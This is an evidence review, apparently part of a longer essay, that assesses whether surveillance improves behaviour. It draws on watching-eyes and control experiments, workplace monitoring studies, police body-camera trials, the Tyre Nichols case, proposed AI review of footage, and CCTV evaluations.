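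In the most recent test, *Revisiting the Watching-Eyes Effect in the Ultimatum Game* (July 2026), Lv, Zhang and colleagues had people in China play the game online for 10 yuan. One player proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. The screen showed either the Eye of Horus, an ancient Egyptian symbol, or a cloud. In the first study, with 260 people, the average offer was 5.56 yuan with the eye and 5.52 with the cloud. In the second, with 256 people, 75 percent of proposers offered an equal split with the eye and 89 percent with the cloud, the reverse of the prediction. The result is consistent with both Nettle's explanation and the skeptics', because players who already offer more than half have little room to become fairer.

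A picture can't lead to anyone being reported, so even a firm finding of no effect would not show that cameras fail. It would only rule out the idea that people respond to any hint of being watched, even without consequences. The evidence on litter suggests that a reminder may help prevent small offenses that most people already consider wrong, but it gives little reason to expect the mere sight of a camera to prevent an assault.

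### Control and distrust

Watching could also make people behave worse if they resent it. The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested a version of this idea in a 2006 article, *The Hidden Costs of Control*. Their game has two players, a principal, who stands for an employer, and an agent, who stands for a worker. It goes as follows:

1. The agent starts with 120 points.
2. The principal either leaves the agent free or imposes a minimum transfer, which is 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the version.
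3. The agent decides how many points to transfer. Each one costs the agent a point and earns the principal two.

An agent who transfers 30 points therefore keeps 90, and the principal gets 60. A purely selfish agent transfers nothing when there is no minimum and exactly 10 when the minimum is 10, so a principal facing such an agent should always impose the minimum.

The calculation changes if some agents are decent but easily offended, and would freely transfer 30 points but only 10 when the principal imposes a minimum of 10. A principal who imposes that minimum earns 20 points from every agent. One who trusts agents and sets no minimum earns 60 from a decent agent and nothing from a selfish one, which is better on average if more than a third of agents are decent. If the minimum is 20 and offended agents transfer only that, control earns 40 points per agent, and trust is better only if more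 than two thirds are decent. Weak control is therefore the most likely to backfire, because it offends people without requiring them to transfer much.

Falk and Kosfeld found that many agents transferred less when the principal imposed a minimum. Agents transferred about 17.5 points on average when the principal required at least 10, and about 23 when the principal left them free. This result became the standard experimental evidence for crowding out.

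Later results were weaker. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 people in all. Some agents again gave less when controlled, but usually not by enough to make control unprofitable. FORRT's online atlas of repeated studies lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also asked their players how motivated they would feel in various imaginary jobs, and the answers did resemble those Falk and Kosfeld had collected. The team then ran the game with another 228 people, who received a flat fee whatever they chose. In this version, resentment did outweigh the benefits of control. People apparently object to control more strongly when objecting does not reduce their pay. This is a reason for caution about surveys that ask employees how they would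 react to monitoring.

The game is also an imperfect model of surveillance. The principal can always work out the transfer from the payoff, so control does not make the agent more visible. Agents take offence at a restriction on what they may do. A camera does not directly restrict anyone, although people may also take it as a sign of distrust.

Herz and Zihlmann (2024), in *Adverse effects of control?*, tested control in a setting closer to a real job. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and introduced a control mechanism after the work relationship had begun. Performance fell, mainly on difficult tasks, and did not change on simple ones. Most of the decline came from workers who had shown motives other than money. An employer who introduces control may therefore lose the most effort from the workers who least needed to be controlled,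 and on the tasks that are hardest to check.

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues surveyed more than 100 American employees for *Stripped of Agency* (2023) and found that those under monitoring were more likely to report taking unapproved breaks, ignoring instructions, deliberately working slowly and stealing office equipment. The survey alone can't establish that monitoring was the cause, since employers may monitor the workplaces where such things already happen. So the researchers also ran an experiment in which about 200 employees had an opportunity to cheat, and the half who were told they would work under electronic surveillance cheated more.

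Their explanation is that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct because somebody else is policing it. Employees who thought their employer treated them fairly reacted less badly. If the explanation is right, Ellison's officers might rely on the software to tell them when they have gone too far. It is hard to know how much weight to give the experiment, though, because its participants had little to lose. An employee who expects to be fired for cheating has a reason to behave that the participants lacked.

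Schlund and Zitek's *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (2024) reports four experiments, with nearly 1,200 people in total, that tested whether it matters if the watcher is a machine. In one, participants came up with ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or an AI system supposedly monitored them. Partway through, both kinds of monitor told them that they were not producing enough ideas. Participants who thought an AI was watching then produced fewer ideas than those who thought a person was. More than 30 percent of the AI group criticized the monitoring, compared with about 7 percent of the other group. People objected less when the researchers presented the AI as a way to help them improve rather than to judge them.

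The experiment is weak evidence about crime, because being rated unproductive by software does not lead people to commit crimes such as assault. But it suggests a problem with Ellison's plan for the police. Officers know that a sergeant who reviews their video can take the circumstances into account. They may see a software alert as a judgment by something that does not understand their work, and some may respond by doing less of it.

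### Monitoring at work

The results look better for monitoring in real jobs, where the stakes are higher. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 American restaurants whose owners had installed software to detect theft by servers. The software searched sales records for suspicious patterns and reported them to managers. For instance, a server might move a drink from a paid bill to another customer's bill and pocket the difference.

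The restaurants adopted the program at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that did not yet. Theft fell by about 22 percent, and revenue rose by about 7 percent, far more than the drop in theft could account for. Pierce and colleagues concluded that most of the change came from servers who stayed in their jobs and behaved differently, not from honest people replacing thieves. The extra revenue may have come from servers who could no longer steal safely and instead put their effort into selling more food and drink, which also earned them larger tips.

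This is the closest workplace parallel to the alarm that Ellison proposed. The study was observational, but the staggered dates make a single outside cause less likely. The parallel is limited because theft leaves a recognizable trace in a cash register's tidy records, while software that examines street video has no such records to work from and makes many more mistakes.

In a longer test, Staats, Dai and colleagues followed 71 hospital units that used radio tags to record whether each member of staff washed their hands when the rules required it (*Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, 2017). Hospital staff often comply with these rules less than half of the time. Compliance rose substantially once individual monitoring began. The gain varied a good deal between units and was larger in those that had already been doing well, which suggests that monitoring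 may help less in the worst workplaces.

In general, electronic monitoring does not seem to make people better at their jobs. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2022), by Ravid, White and colleagues, combined 94 samples with 23,461 people. The correlation between monitoring and performance was −0.01, which is practically zero. Monitored workers were slightly more stressed, but the correlation was 0.11, which accounts for only about 1 percent of the differences in stress between people. Workers had a better opinion of monitoring when it was less invasive and employers were open about its purpose.

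The average effect of zero is compatible with the results from restaurants and hospitals if monitoring works on some kinds of conduct and not on others. Stealing from the till and failing to wash hands are specific acts that a program or sensor can recognize and a worker can easily avoid. "Performance" is broader, ranging from typing speed to the quality of ideas, and much of it depends on skill, which monitoring can't supply. Monitoring may also lead workers to improve the part of the job that the employer measures and neglect the rest. The mixed results suggest that AI surveillance would be more effective at preventing clearly defined offenses than at producing good behavior in general.

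### After the watching stops

To find out whether surveillance has made people better, a researcher has to end it and keep measuring their behavior. Few researchers have done this, but the results of the two clearest cases agree.

In the coffee room, payments rose every time pictures of eyes replaced the flowers and fell every time the flowers came back. If the eyes had taught people a habit of paying, payments in the flower weeks should have risen gradually, but Bateson and colleagues found no trend over the ten weeks. Ten weeks may be too short to form a habit, and a picture is a feeble form of watching, so on its own this would be weak evidence.

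The hospital study is much stronger, because it covered three and a half years of a real form of monitoring. Hand-washing compliance rose at first, then gradually declined while the system was still running. When several units later stopped individual monitoring, compliance fell below its level from before the monitoring started. It should have stayed above that level if the staff had learned to wash their hands for their own reasons, or returned to it if the tags had merely added some outside pressure.

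Crowding out would explain this. Nurses who once washed their hands because they cared about patients may have come to see it as something they did for the system, and so had less reason to do it when the system was gone. Other explanations are possible, because the units that stopped monitoring were not chosen at random. A hospital that abandons its monitoring may have lost interest in hand-washing in general, and the staff would notice. The researchers concluded that monitoring can improve compliance dramatically, but only with lasting commitment from managers.

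On this evidence, the answer to Diamandis's question is that people mostly act better while they are being watched, and that the improvement can fade even then. The gradual decline in the hospitals fits Bentham's expectation that people test an inspector and relax when they find that inspection is loose. It fits less well with Foucault's prisoner, who keeps enforcing the rules on himself. But the hospital staff could know that the monitoring had ended, whereas the prisoner in the panopticon never learns whether the tower is empty. If a city switched off its cameras and told nobody, good behavior might last longer, at least until people noticed that nothing happened to those who misbehaved.

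The fading also matters when cameras are permanent. Rotella and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which pictures of eyes made people more generous only if they appeared briefly, before participants had time to get used to them. Someone who has walked past the same camera every day for years has had that time. Real consequences could still keep the camera effective, as when a speeding fine reminds a driver that it works.

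### From employees to citizens

The laboratory experiments are useful for showing why people react to observation, because researchers can change one thing and hold the rest constant. They are less useful for predicting how large the reaction will be elsewhere. Volunteers spend a few minutes dividing $10 or 10 yuan, while a person deciding whether to hit someone outside a bar is often drunk or angry and has far more to lose. As Nettle noted, volunteers also know from the start that they are under observation. An experiment that adds a picture or a monitor therefore compares people who are watched with people who are watched a little more, and may miss most of the difference between being watched and being alone.

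Workplace studies avoid these problems because the people in them are doing their real jobs, sometimes for years. Their weakness is that much of what makes monitoring effective comes from employment itself. A restaurant server logs in under a name and a nurse wears a tag, so both are already identified, and both know the rule they are supposed to follow. The manager who gets the report can speak to them the next day, cut their hours or dismiss them without proving anything in court. They also accepted the job and can leave if they find the monitoring intolerable.

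The restaurant result may not apply to the street, because a pedestrian has no manager and any of the steps between recording him and punishing him may fail. Police officers are an intermediate case because they are employees, like the nurses, but their behavior on the job depends partly on how the public treats them.

Employers also measured the conduct they wanted to increase or reduce, such as handwashing and drink theft. Nobody in the restaurants counted the conversations that servers stopped having because the system might misread them. An employer may reasonably consider that a minor loss, but losing such conversations in a public square would matter more.

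## Trials of police body cameras

Diamandis rested his claim mainly on police body cameras, which was a sensible choice. Officers carry weapons and make quick decisions about people who are often frightened, angry or drunk, so their conduct matters much more than whether someone pays for coffee. Researchers have also run many randomized trials of the cameras. The trial Diamandis quoted was the first, and its results were much more favorable than those of most later trials.

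### The Rialto trial

All 54 frontline police officers in Rialto, a southern Californian city of about 100,000 people, took part in a year-long experiment that began in February 2012. In *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force*, Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2014) explain that they randomly assigned cameras to shifts rather than to officers. They did this because two groups of 27 officers would have been too small to reveal anything but a very large effect, and because officers kept changing partners. Over the year, weekly draws assigned 489 shifts with cameras and 499 without. On camera shifts, officers recorded almost every encounter and told people that they were doing so.

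The researchers counted an incident as use of force if officers went beyond a basic hold and used pepper spray, a baton, a Taser, a dog or a gun. The counts came from officers' own reports and don't show how much force an officer used or whether it was justified, so a lower count could reflect fewer necessary uses of force as well as fewer abuses.

| | Year before the trial | Trial year, all shifts | Shifts with cameras | Shifts without cameras |
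|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of force | 67 | 25 | 8 | 17 |
| Complaints by citizens | 24 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Diamandis wrote that force dropped 60 percent and complaints 88 percent. Both figures compare the trial year with the year before. Complaints did fall 88 percent, from 24 to 3. Force fell 63 percent according to the paper's table but 58 percent according to its text, an unexplained discrepancy. Diamandis gave the figures right after explaining that shifts were randomly assigned to be "camera on" or "camera off", so his readers would naturally assume they compare the two kinds of shift. Officers used force 52 percent less often on camera shifts than on the others. Two of the three complaints concerned camera shifts, but three complaints are too few to support any conclusion.

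Other changes in Rialto could have contributed to the fall in complaints from one year to the next. Complaints there were already volatile, having dropped from 51 to 24 in the year before the trial, when nobody was wearing a camera.

The difference in force between shifts could also be due to chance. If cameras had no effect, each of the 25 incidents would have been about equally likely to happen on either kind of shift, and a split at least as uneven as 17 to 8 would still occur about one time in nine. In the paper's main statistical model, the rate of force without cameras was 2.1 times the rate with them, but the data are compatible with ratios from 0.9 to 4.8. A second calculation, based on the number of contacts with the public, found a statistically significant difference. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates programs, lists the result as significant. The Rialto result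 seems promising but needed repeating, as Ariel and colleagues wrote.

Another difficulty is that the same officers worked shifts with and without cameras. In the year before the trial they used force 67 times, or about 33 times in half of their shifts. In the trial year they used it 17 times in the half without cameras, so force fell by about half even on those shifts. The researchers think the officers learned better habits on camera and kept them when they weren't wearing one. If so, comparing the two kinds of shift understates the benefit. But Rialto's police chief ran the experiment himself, in a small department, and officers may have been more careful that year, or reported less, because they knew he was counting how often they used force.

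The hospital staff washed their hands less once monitoring ended, which is a reason to doubt that the officers' habits would have lasted without the cameras. A Rialto officer who had no camera for one shift could expect to wear one again within days, which is very different from knowing that monitoring has ended for good.

The researchers also could not tell whether the officers or the people they dealt with had changed their behavior. A person who hears that a camera is running may calm down, which gives the officer less reason to use force. According to the officers' reports, they nearly always used force in response to something the other person did, and alcohol played a part in more than half of the incidents. Taser, which made the cameras, helped the researchers equip the officers, and the police department and a criminology center paid for the research.

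### Ten more trials

Ten trials in eight police forces repeated the work, but the finding did not hold for use of force. Diamandis, however, wrote in Metatrends that Cambridge researchers had repeated it in ten more forces and that "the core finding largely holds." *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) combined results from 2,122 officers and 4,915 shifts. Officers used force 785 times on shifts with cameras and 761 times on shifts without them. After the researchers allowed for the number of arrests, the average effect was practically zero.

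Individual sites differed widely from the average. At three sites combined, officers used force 76 times on shifts with cameras, compared with 140 times on shifts without them. At most of the others, they used force more often on camera shifts, and at one site they used it about twice as often, 53 times compared with 26. The busiest site recorded 363 uses of force on each kind of shift. The researchers called the increases puzzling because officers who know they are being recorded should have more reason for restraint.

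The study's title also refers to an unexpected increase in assaults on officers, from 22 per 1,000 arrests on shifts without cameras to 25 on shifts with them. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the two smallest sites, which had only eight assaults between them. Officers may also be more likely to report an assault when they have it on video. The result is therefore too weak to justify warning officers that cameras endanger them, but it also doesn't support the idea that cameras protect them.

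### Control of the record button

The most likely explanation for the mixed results is how much freedom officers had to decide when to record. Under the researchers' rules, officers had to record every encounter from the start and announce that they were recording, but not all the police forces enforced those rules. In *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*, Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) used data from the cameras to group the ten sites by how well officers had complied. They counted it as a breach if there was any footage from a shift meant to have no cameras, or no footage from a shift meant to have them.

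At sites where officers followed the rules on shifts with and without cameras, they used force 37 percent less often on camera shifts. At sites where officers kept the cameras off on no-camera shifts but decided for themselves when to record on camera shifts, they used force 71 percent more often on camera shifts. At the other four sites, officers used the cameras as they liked on every shift, and the researchers found no difference in the use of force between the two kinds of shift.

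One possible reason is that officers who can choose when to record often switch on the camera when an argument is already getting out of hand. By then it is too late for the camera to prevent the argument, and a suspect may feel provoked when told they are being recorded. Officers who are recording may also report minor force that they would otherwise have left out.

This is the best available evidence for the always-on part of Ellison's design, in which officers could not turn off the camera. It is still weaker than a randomized trial of recording rules, because the researchers planned the analysis in advance but did not randomly assign police forces to strict or loose rules. A force that gets its officers to follow an inconvenient protocol for months probably supervises them well in other respects, and good supervision may be what makes cameras effective.

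### Complaints

The claim that Rialto's result "largely holds" has better support for complaints, but only in the comparison from one year to the next. *Contagious Accountability* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) reports that complaints at seven sites fell 93 percent, from 1,539 in the year before the cameras to an annual rate of 113. One of the seven has exactly the same numbers of officers, shifts and complaints as Rialto, so the study adds six new sites to the original result.

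During the trials, however, citizens made 27 complaints about shifts with cameras and 30 about shifts without them, which is no real difference. The researchers argue that cameras changed whole departments, including officers not wearing them, which they call "contagious accountability." They found it hard, "perhaps naively," to think of another explanation for such a large fall in complaints.

The fall in complaints could have other explanations. A department that signs up for an experiment on complaints may handle them differently that year, for example by settling more of them informally. Complaints also fell by more than nine tenths on shifts when nobody was recording, which is so large a drop that it raises the question of whether the departments counted the same things in both years. Contagion would be a more convincing explanation if complaints had stayed level in similar departments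 without cameras, but the study did not include any.

### The Washington trial

The largest test took place in Washington, DC. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock randomly assigned 2,224 officers either to wear a camera (1,189) or to go without one (1,035). They assigned officers rather than shifts, so no officer was supposed to alternate between wearing a camera and not wearing one. They published their analysis plan before seeing any results, and two teams did the calculations separately.

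They found no significant effect on use of force, complaints, arrests for disorderly conduct or any other outcome. Their best estimate was that cameras led to 74 more uses of force a year for every 1,000 officers, plus or minus about 170, and 57 more complaints, plus or minus about 80. The results were similar in each of the city's seven police districts.

Failure to use the cameras can't explain why Washington had no reduction in force. Officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for those without. Department policy required them to start recording as soon as they were sent to a call, and on 98 percent of days in 2016 they averaged at least one uploaded video per call. This was fairly close to the strict recording that was associated with less force at three of the earlier sites.

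Contagion doesn't explain the lack of difference between the groups either. Officers with and without cameras answered about a third of calls together, so the cameras could have influenced officers who weren't wearing them. But then force and complaints should have fallen in both groups once the cameras arrived, as they did in Rialto, and Yokum and colleagues found no such change.

The researchers thought officers might have got used to the cameras, or that phones and street cameras might already record so much that one more camera made little difference. To test the second idea, they looked at use of force at night, when fewer bystanders are filming, and again found no effect. The Lab @ DC, the city government's research team, advised other departments not to expect dramatic reductions from cameras alone. It added that cameras might still affect a small number of incidents, too few to show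 up in an average. This matters because the cases that worry people most, like the one in Memphis, are rare.

### Reviews and later trials

*Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) combines the evidence from 30 studies completed by September 2019, 20 of them randomized. Officers with cameras received 16.6 percent fewer complaints than officers without, although the data are compatible with anything from a 30 percent fall to almost no change. They also used force 6.8 percent less often, but the plausible range is from a 20 percent fall to an 8 percent rise, so the cameras may have had no effect on the use of force.

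The lower number of complaints may partly reflect people's reluctance to complain when there is a video. Discouraging false complaints is a benefit, but some people with genuine grievances may also decide not to complain.

Lum and colleagues judged that in 80 percent of the studies the camera group had probably influenced the comparison group, which tends to hide any effect the cameras have. Officers with a camera also have more reason to record every use of force, which may hide the effect too. The true reduction could therefore be larger than 6.8 percent, but neither problem is nearly large enough to raise it to the 60 percent that Diamandis quoted.

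The review also supports the idea that the effect of cameras depends on how much discretion officers have over recording. Officers with little or no choice used force about 16 percent less often with cameras, while those with a lot of choice used it about 22 percent more often. Neither figure is statistically significant on its own, but the trend toward more force with more discretion is. This evidence is only partly independent, because the review includes the ten trials in which the pattern first appeared. In the five studies whose officers followed the instructions best, force was 29 percent lower with cameras, which is statistically significant.

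Cameras may also have a larger effect in police departments with more problems. Complaints fell 38 percent in departments that had recently been through a scandal or an official review, compared with 10 percent in the others, though the gap could be due to chance. This could help explain why Rialto and Washington had such different results.

A year later, Williams, Weil and colleagues (2021) added the most recent and largest studies to the earlier ones in *Body-Worn Cameras in Policing* and found more support for an effect, particularly on police use of force. They also weighed benefits against costs. Jens Ludwig, a co-author, said in a press release from the University of Chicago Crime Lab that cameras are "not a panacea" but are probably worth the money. Citadel, an investment firm, paid for the report. The Crime Lab had also received two small travel grants, of $5,000 each, for other work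 with the Chicago police from Axon (formerly Taser), a leading seller of body cameras.

The two reviews disagree less than it seems. Lum and colleagues concluded that no one has shown that cameras reduce force, but a city deciding whether to buy them can reasonably go by the best estimate, which is a small but uncertain reduction. Police violence kills people and leads to expensive legal settlements, so preventing even a little of it may justify the price of many cameras. Neither review supports the claim that officers on camera are reliably on their best behavior.

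Other results are mixed. CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras* gives an Australian trial its worst grade for both force and complaints, which means that cameras seem to have made both worse, but rates a Turkish program as promising. *What evidence supports the use of Body Worn Cameras*, a review covering several public services, counts four studies with significantly less force and one with slightly more. In a randomized trial in Brazil, cameras calmed encounters between police and citizens. Results vary so much that a police chief can't predict from the average what cameras will do in one town.

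### The people in front of the camera

Ellison said that citizens would also be on their best behavior, and Diamandis wrote that when an encounter is on the record "both sides behave better." Body-camera trials offer some evidence about these claims because the camera faces the citizen rather than the officer.

The most direct measure is how often people assault or resist officers. Across 15 studies, Lum and colleagues found 16 percent more assaults and resistance with cameras, but the data are compatible with anything from a 5 percent fall to a 41 percent rise. Some of the increase may be due to officers reporting incidents more carefully. Still, if being recorded made people behave noticeably better toward the police, a reduction would probably have appeared by now.

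One reason may be that people don't notice the camera. Lum and colleagues cite three studies in which most people who had dealt with an officer could not remember whether the officer was wearing one. A camera can't deter people who don't notice it, which is why Ariel and colleagues considered the spoken announcement an essential part of the treatment in their trials. Ellison's plan depends on citizens knowing that they are on camera wherever they go. They may come to know this in general but could still forget it in the middle of a quarrel.

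Trials outside the police might give a clearer answer, because employees who don't carry weapons or make arrests have less influence on how the other person behaves. There are few so far. *Body-worn cameras to prevent workplace aggression among ticket inspectors*, a plan for a randomized trial, notes that earlier studies of ambulance crews and prison staff typically didn't assign cameras at random.

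### What AI review would add

In their Rialto paper, Ariel and colleagues argued that a body camera can "almost guarantee apprehension" for misconduct it records, but that is true only if somebody watches the recording. In Washington, roughly 1,200 officers each uploading 665 11-minute videos a year would produce about 145,000 hours of footage. Watching it all would occupy some 70 people full time. An officer can therefore expect nobody to see a given video unless someone complains or gets hurt.

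Software could change that, so Ellison's defenders can fairly say the disappointing trials tested only half of his idea. In their paper on complaints, Ariel and colleagues argued that cameras work only if people believe the footage can be used. Officers would have more reason to believe this if they knew software examined every minute of footage.

None of the 30 studies that Lum and colleagues reviewed tested software that examines the footage, so they can't show whether it would improve officers' conduct. In 29 of them, researchers compared officers who had cameras with officers who did not. In the other, the officers with cameras also read out a script. Some companies, such as Truleo, already sell programs that transcribe the sound from body cameras and rate how officers speak to people. To find out whether such a program improves conduct, researchers would need to give every officer a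 camera, have the software review the footage of a randomly chosen half, and tell the officers which half they were in. They would also need a measure of conduct that doesn't come from the software, because the reviewed officers could look worse if the program found incidents that used to go unreported.

False alarms would be a problem because force is rare. Rialto's officers had 43,289 recorded contacts with the public during the trial year and used force in 25 incidents, or about one contact in 1,700. If software caught all 25 and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other contacts, it would raise 433 false alarms, about 17 for every real one. Rialto would get about eight false alarms a week, which a sergeant could check. A department with 100 times as many contacts would get nearly 120 a day, too many for a chief to treat each one as an emergency.

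Someone would have to review even the correct alarms, since most force is lawful and software can't easily tell which force is not. Experts can't always tell either. The Rialto paper describes a dispute in which a team of field researchers and a panel appointed by a presidential commission examined the same incidents and could not agree on which involved improper force. A program trained on human judgments would reproduce that disagreement. It would probably do better with simpler questions, such as whether an officer announced the recording or called for medical help.

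### The killing of Tyre Nichols

Ellison's example was the death of Tyre Nichols, a 29-year-old Black man whom Memphis police stopped in his car on the evening of 7 January 2023. Officers pulled him out and used pepper spray and a Taser on him, and he ran. Several minutes later, other officers caught him near his mother's house and beat him for about three minutes. He died in a hospital on 10 January.

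The officers who beat Nichols belonged to a department that routinely used body cameras, and several were wearing one. Officers' body cameras recorded the first stop and much of what followed, and a police camera on a utility pole filmed the beating from above. Demetrius Haley, one of the five officers later charged, had not switched on his camera for the first stop, but a colleague's was running. On the recordings, officers say that Nichols had reached for a gun, which the video did not support. Perhaps they expected their account to matter more than the footage, or expected nobody to check the footage, or were too angry to think about cameras.

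Ellison's plan was for software to alert the chief at once, but the beating lasted only three minutes. The software would have had to recognize it in the dark, from cameras that were moving violently or pressed against someone's body, although the camera on the pole had a clear view. Someone at headquarters would then have had to see the alert, understand it and radio the officers to stop. If all that took 90 seconds, the alert would have cut the beating in half and might have saved Nichols's life, but it would not have made the attack impossible, as Ellison claimed it would.

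An alert about the first stop would have left more time to intervene, because several minutes passed before officers caught Nichols again. A commander who saw how violently that stop had begun could have sent a supervisor or called off the chase. But the software would have had to distinguish that stop from all the other times police use a Taser on someone who struggles, and the commander would have had to decide that this stop was different.

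A live alert would probably have been most useful after the beating. Nichols sat on the ground in handcuffs, badly injured, for more than 20 minutes before an ambulance took him away. Federal prosecutors said the officers did not tell the medics or their own supervisor that they had hit him. If someone at headquarters had already seen the video, they could have told the medics about the beating, and Nichols might have received proper treatment sooner.

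The threat of a live alert might also have deterred the officers from the start. Ellison may be right that they would have held back if they had felt sure of being seen, but that depends on what they thought would happen to them afterwards. The prosecutions show how uncertain punishment is, even with the crime on video. Two of the five, Desmond Mills and Emmitt Martin, pleaded guilty to federal charges. In October 2024, a federal jury convicted Haley, Tadarrius Bean and Justin Smith of witness tampering. It also convicted Haley of violating Nichols's civil rights and injuring him, but acquitted all three of causing his death. In May 2025, a state jury acquitted the same three of every charge, including second-degree murder. That August, a federal judge ordered a new trial on the federal charges because of concern that the original judge might have been biased. At that point, more than two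 and a half years after the beating, only the convictions of the two men who had pleaded guilty still stood.

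## Studies of street cameras, license plate readers and speed cameras

Body-worn cameras record people only while they are dealing with an officer, but Ellison's claim about citizens and Diamandis's claim about a world where no one can hide also cover everyone else. The best evidence on everyone else comes from cameras fixed to poles and buildings. Cities rarely let researchers choose at random which streets get cameras, so most of the studies are observational, and their value depends on the comparisons the researchers made.

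### Estimating an effect without random assignment

Crime may be rising or falling across the whole city, so researchers usually compare the change on streets with cameras to the change on similar streets without them. This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose thefts fall from 100 to 80 a year on the streets with cameras and from 100 to 90 on the others. Researchers would estimate that the cameras prevented 10 thefts a year, since thefts would probably have fallen by the other 10 anyway. This assumes that both groups of streets would have followed the same trend without the cameras.

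The assumption often fails because police tend to put cameras where crime is worst. Alexandrie (2017), in *Surveillance cameras and crime*, explains that this can make cameras look either more or less effective than they are. A street that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a more ordinary one next, even without a camera. This is called regression to the mean, and it makes the camera look more effective than it is. But if the cause of the increase remains, such as a new drug market, crime stays high and the camera looks useless. The most convincing studies come from cities where the choice of streets, or the date of installation, had little to do with crime.

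Offenders may also move to nearby streets that the cameras don't cover, which criminologists call displacement. Researchers check for it by counting crimes just outside the cameras' view. Displacement is doubly misleading if the crimes move to the comparison streets, because crime then falls in one group and rises in the other while the total stays the same. Crime can also fall in the surrounding streets if offenders don't know where the coverage ends and avoid the whole area.

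### The 40-year review

The 13 percent that Diamandis quoted comes from *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019), which combined 76 evaluations, including 34 from the United Kingdom and 24 from the United States. CCTV, or closed-circuit television, is the usual British name for surveillance cameras. Each evaluation counted crimes before and after installation, both in an area with cameras and in one without. Diamandis reported the overall figure correctly, and he was also right that crime in car parks fell by over a third. He left out the less favorable results, which appear in *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*, a summary of the review by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales.

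| Setting or type of crime | Evaluations | Crime compared with areas without cameras |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76 | 13% lower |
| Car parks | 8 | 37% lower |
| Residential areas | 16 | 12% lower |
| City and town centers | 33 | No clear difference |
| Housing complexes | 10 | Clearly lower in 2 of the 10 |
| Public transport | 4 | No clear difference in any |
| Drug crime | 6 | 20% lower |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 14% lower |
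| Property crime | 22 | 14% lower |
| Violent crime | 29 | No clear difference |

Of the 33 evaluations of cameras in city centers, seven found less crime and three found more. Violent crime fell by an average of about 5 percent, but the data are compatible with anything from a 14 percent fall to a 5 percent rise. Piza told the trade publication SecurityWorldMarket, in *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought* (2018), that cities with a violence problem should consider whether the money would do more good elsewhere. The pattern fits Becker's model fairly well, since a car thief can choose another car park or another day, while somebody who throws a punch outside a bar usually hasn't considered the consequences.

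The College of Policing considers the review's evidence strong, but Gaffney, Jolliffe and White (2023), in *CCTV Toolkit technical report*, rated the review "low" on a standard checklist, partly because Piza and colleagues did not list the characteristics of each evaluation or assess its risk of bias. Gaffney and colleagues still called the review the best evidence available. They also noted that the evaluations' results differed far more than chance would explain, so the average does not reliably predict what cameras will do in any particular place.

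In an area with 1,000 recorded crimes a year, a 13 percent reduction would mean 130 fewer crimes. Given the statistical uncertainty in the average, the cameras could be preventing between 65 and 180. Gaffney and colleagues treated the same result as an odds ratio, like the one in the study of littering, and so converted it into a reduction of 10.1 percent, or 101 crimes.

The figure of 130 crimes is also relative to what would have happened without the cameras. If crime in similar areas fell from 1,000 to 900 that year, the area with cameras should end up at 783, which is 117 fewer crimes than without them. A mayor who credited the cameras with the whole drop of 217 would be claiming nearly twice their real effect.

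Much of the 13 percent reduction may not be due to cameras. Cities installed cameras alone in only 36 of the 76 evaluations, and there crime was about 8 percent lower, a result just short of statistical significance. In the 14 evaluations where cities combined cameras with several other measures, such as better lighting, fences or guards, crime was 34 percent lower. Diamandis's sensors would mostly come without such measures.

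Of the 50 evaluations with data on neighboring areas, only six showed crime moving there.

### Does it matter whether anyone is watching?

In the review, crime was 15 percent lower in areas where staff watched the cameras live than in areas without cameras. It was only about 2 percent lower where the cameras just recorded, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two kinds of scheme was statistically significant. This one result helps Ellison's case, because software could in principle monitor every camera live.

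But the cities that used live monitoring may have differed in other ways. Gaffney and colleagues report that 30 of the 34 British evaluations involved live monitoring and none definitely lacked it. British schemes were also more successful in general. Some of the apparent benefit of monitoring may therefore come from something else about British schemes, such as their locations.

In a well-run scheme, a human operator who notices a fight can also do something about it. Gaffney and colleagues describe an earlier study of 13 English schemes in which operators often had no direct line to the police. When they saw a crime, they had to dial the public emergency number, where their calls got no priority. Cameras also performed poorly at night, and leaves blocked the view of some in summer. Software that raised an alarm in such a control room would not have given operators a faster way to reach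 the police. Piza similarly said that live monitoring might reduce violence if it brought officers to the scene before a confrontation escalated.

### Medellín, Montevideo and China

The best evidence that cameras can deter people without any monitoring comes from Medellín, Colombia. *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (2020) studies a program there that allocated cameras almost at random. The city did not add staff to watch the new cameras, and prosecutors could not use the footage. Crimes fell anyway, and so did arrests. If the cameras had worked by putting offenders in prison, arrests should have gone up. The researchers concluded that the cameras deterred people, and they found no sign that crime had moved elsewhere.

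The Medellín result seems to conflict with the review's finding on unmonitored cameras. Offenders may not have known that nobody was watching. Bentham would have expected them to find out, and the effect might then have faded.

In Montevideo, the capital of Uruguay, police officers watched the cameras continuously and could send patrols. The economists Munyo and Rossi compared street segments that got cameras at different times from 2013 onward with segments that got none. Crime fell by about 20 percent on the segments with cameras, with no clear increase nearby. Most of the reduction was in theft and robbery. They found no effect on assault and domestic violence, which the city's police consider mostly indoor crimes. Munyo and Rossi attribute the fall to the cameras and the extra police presence together.

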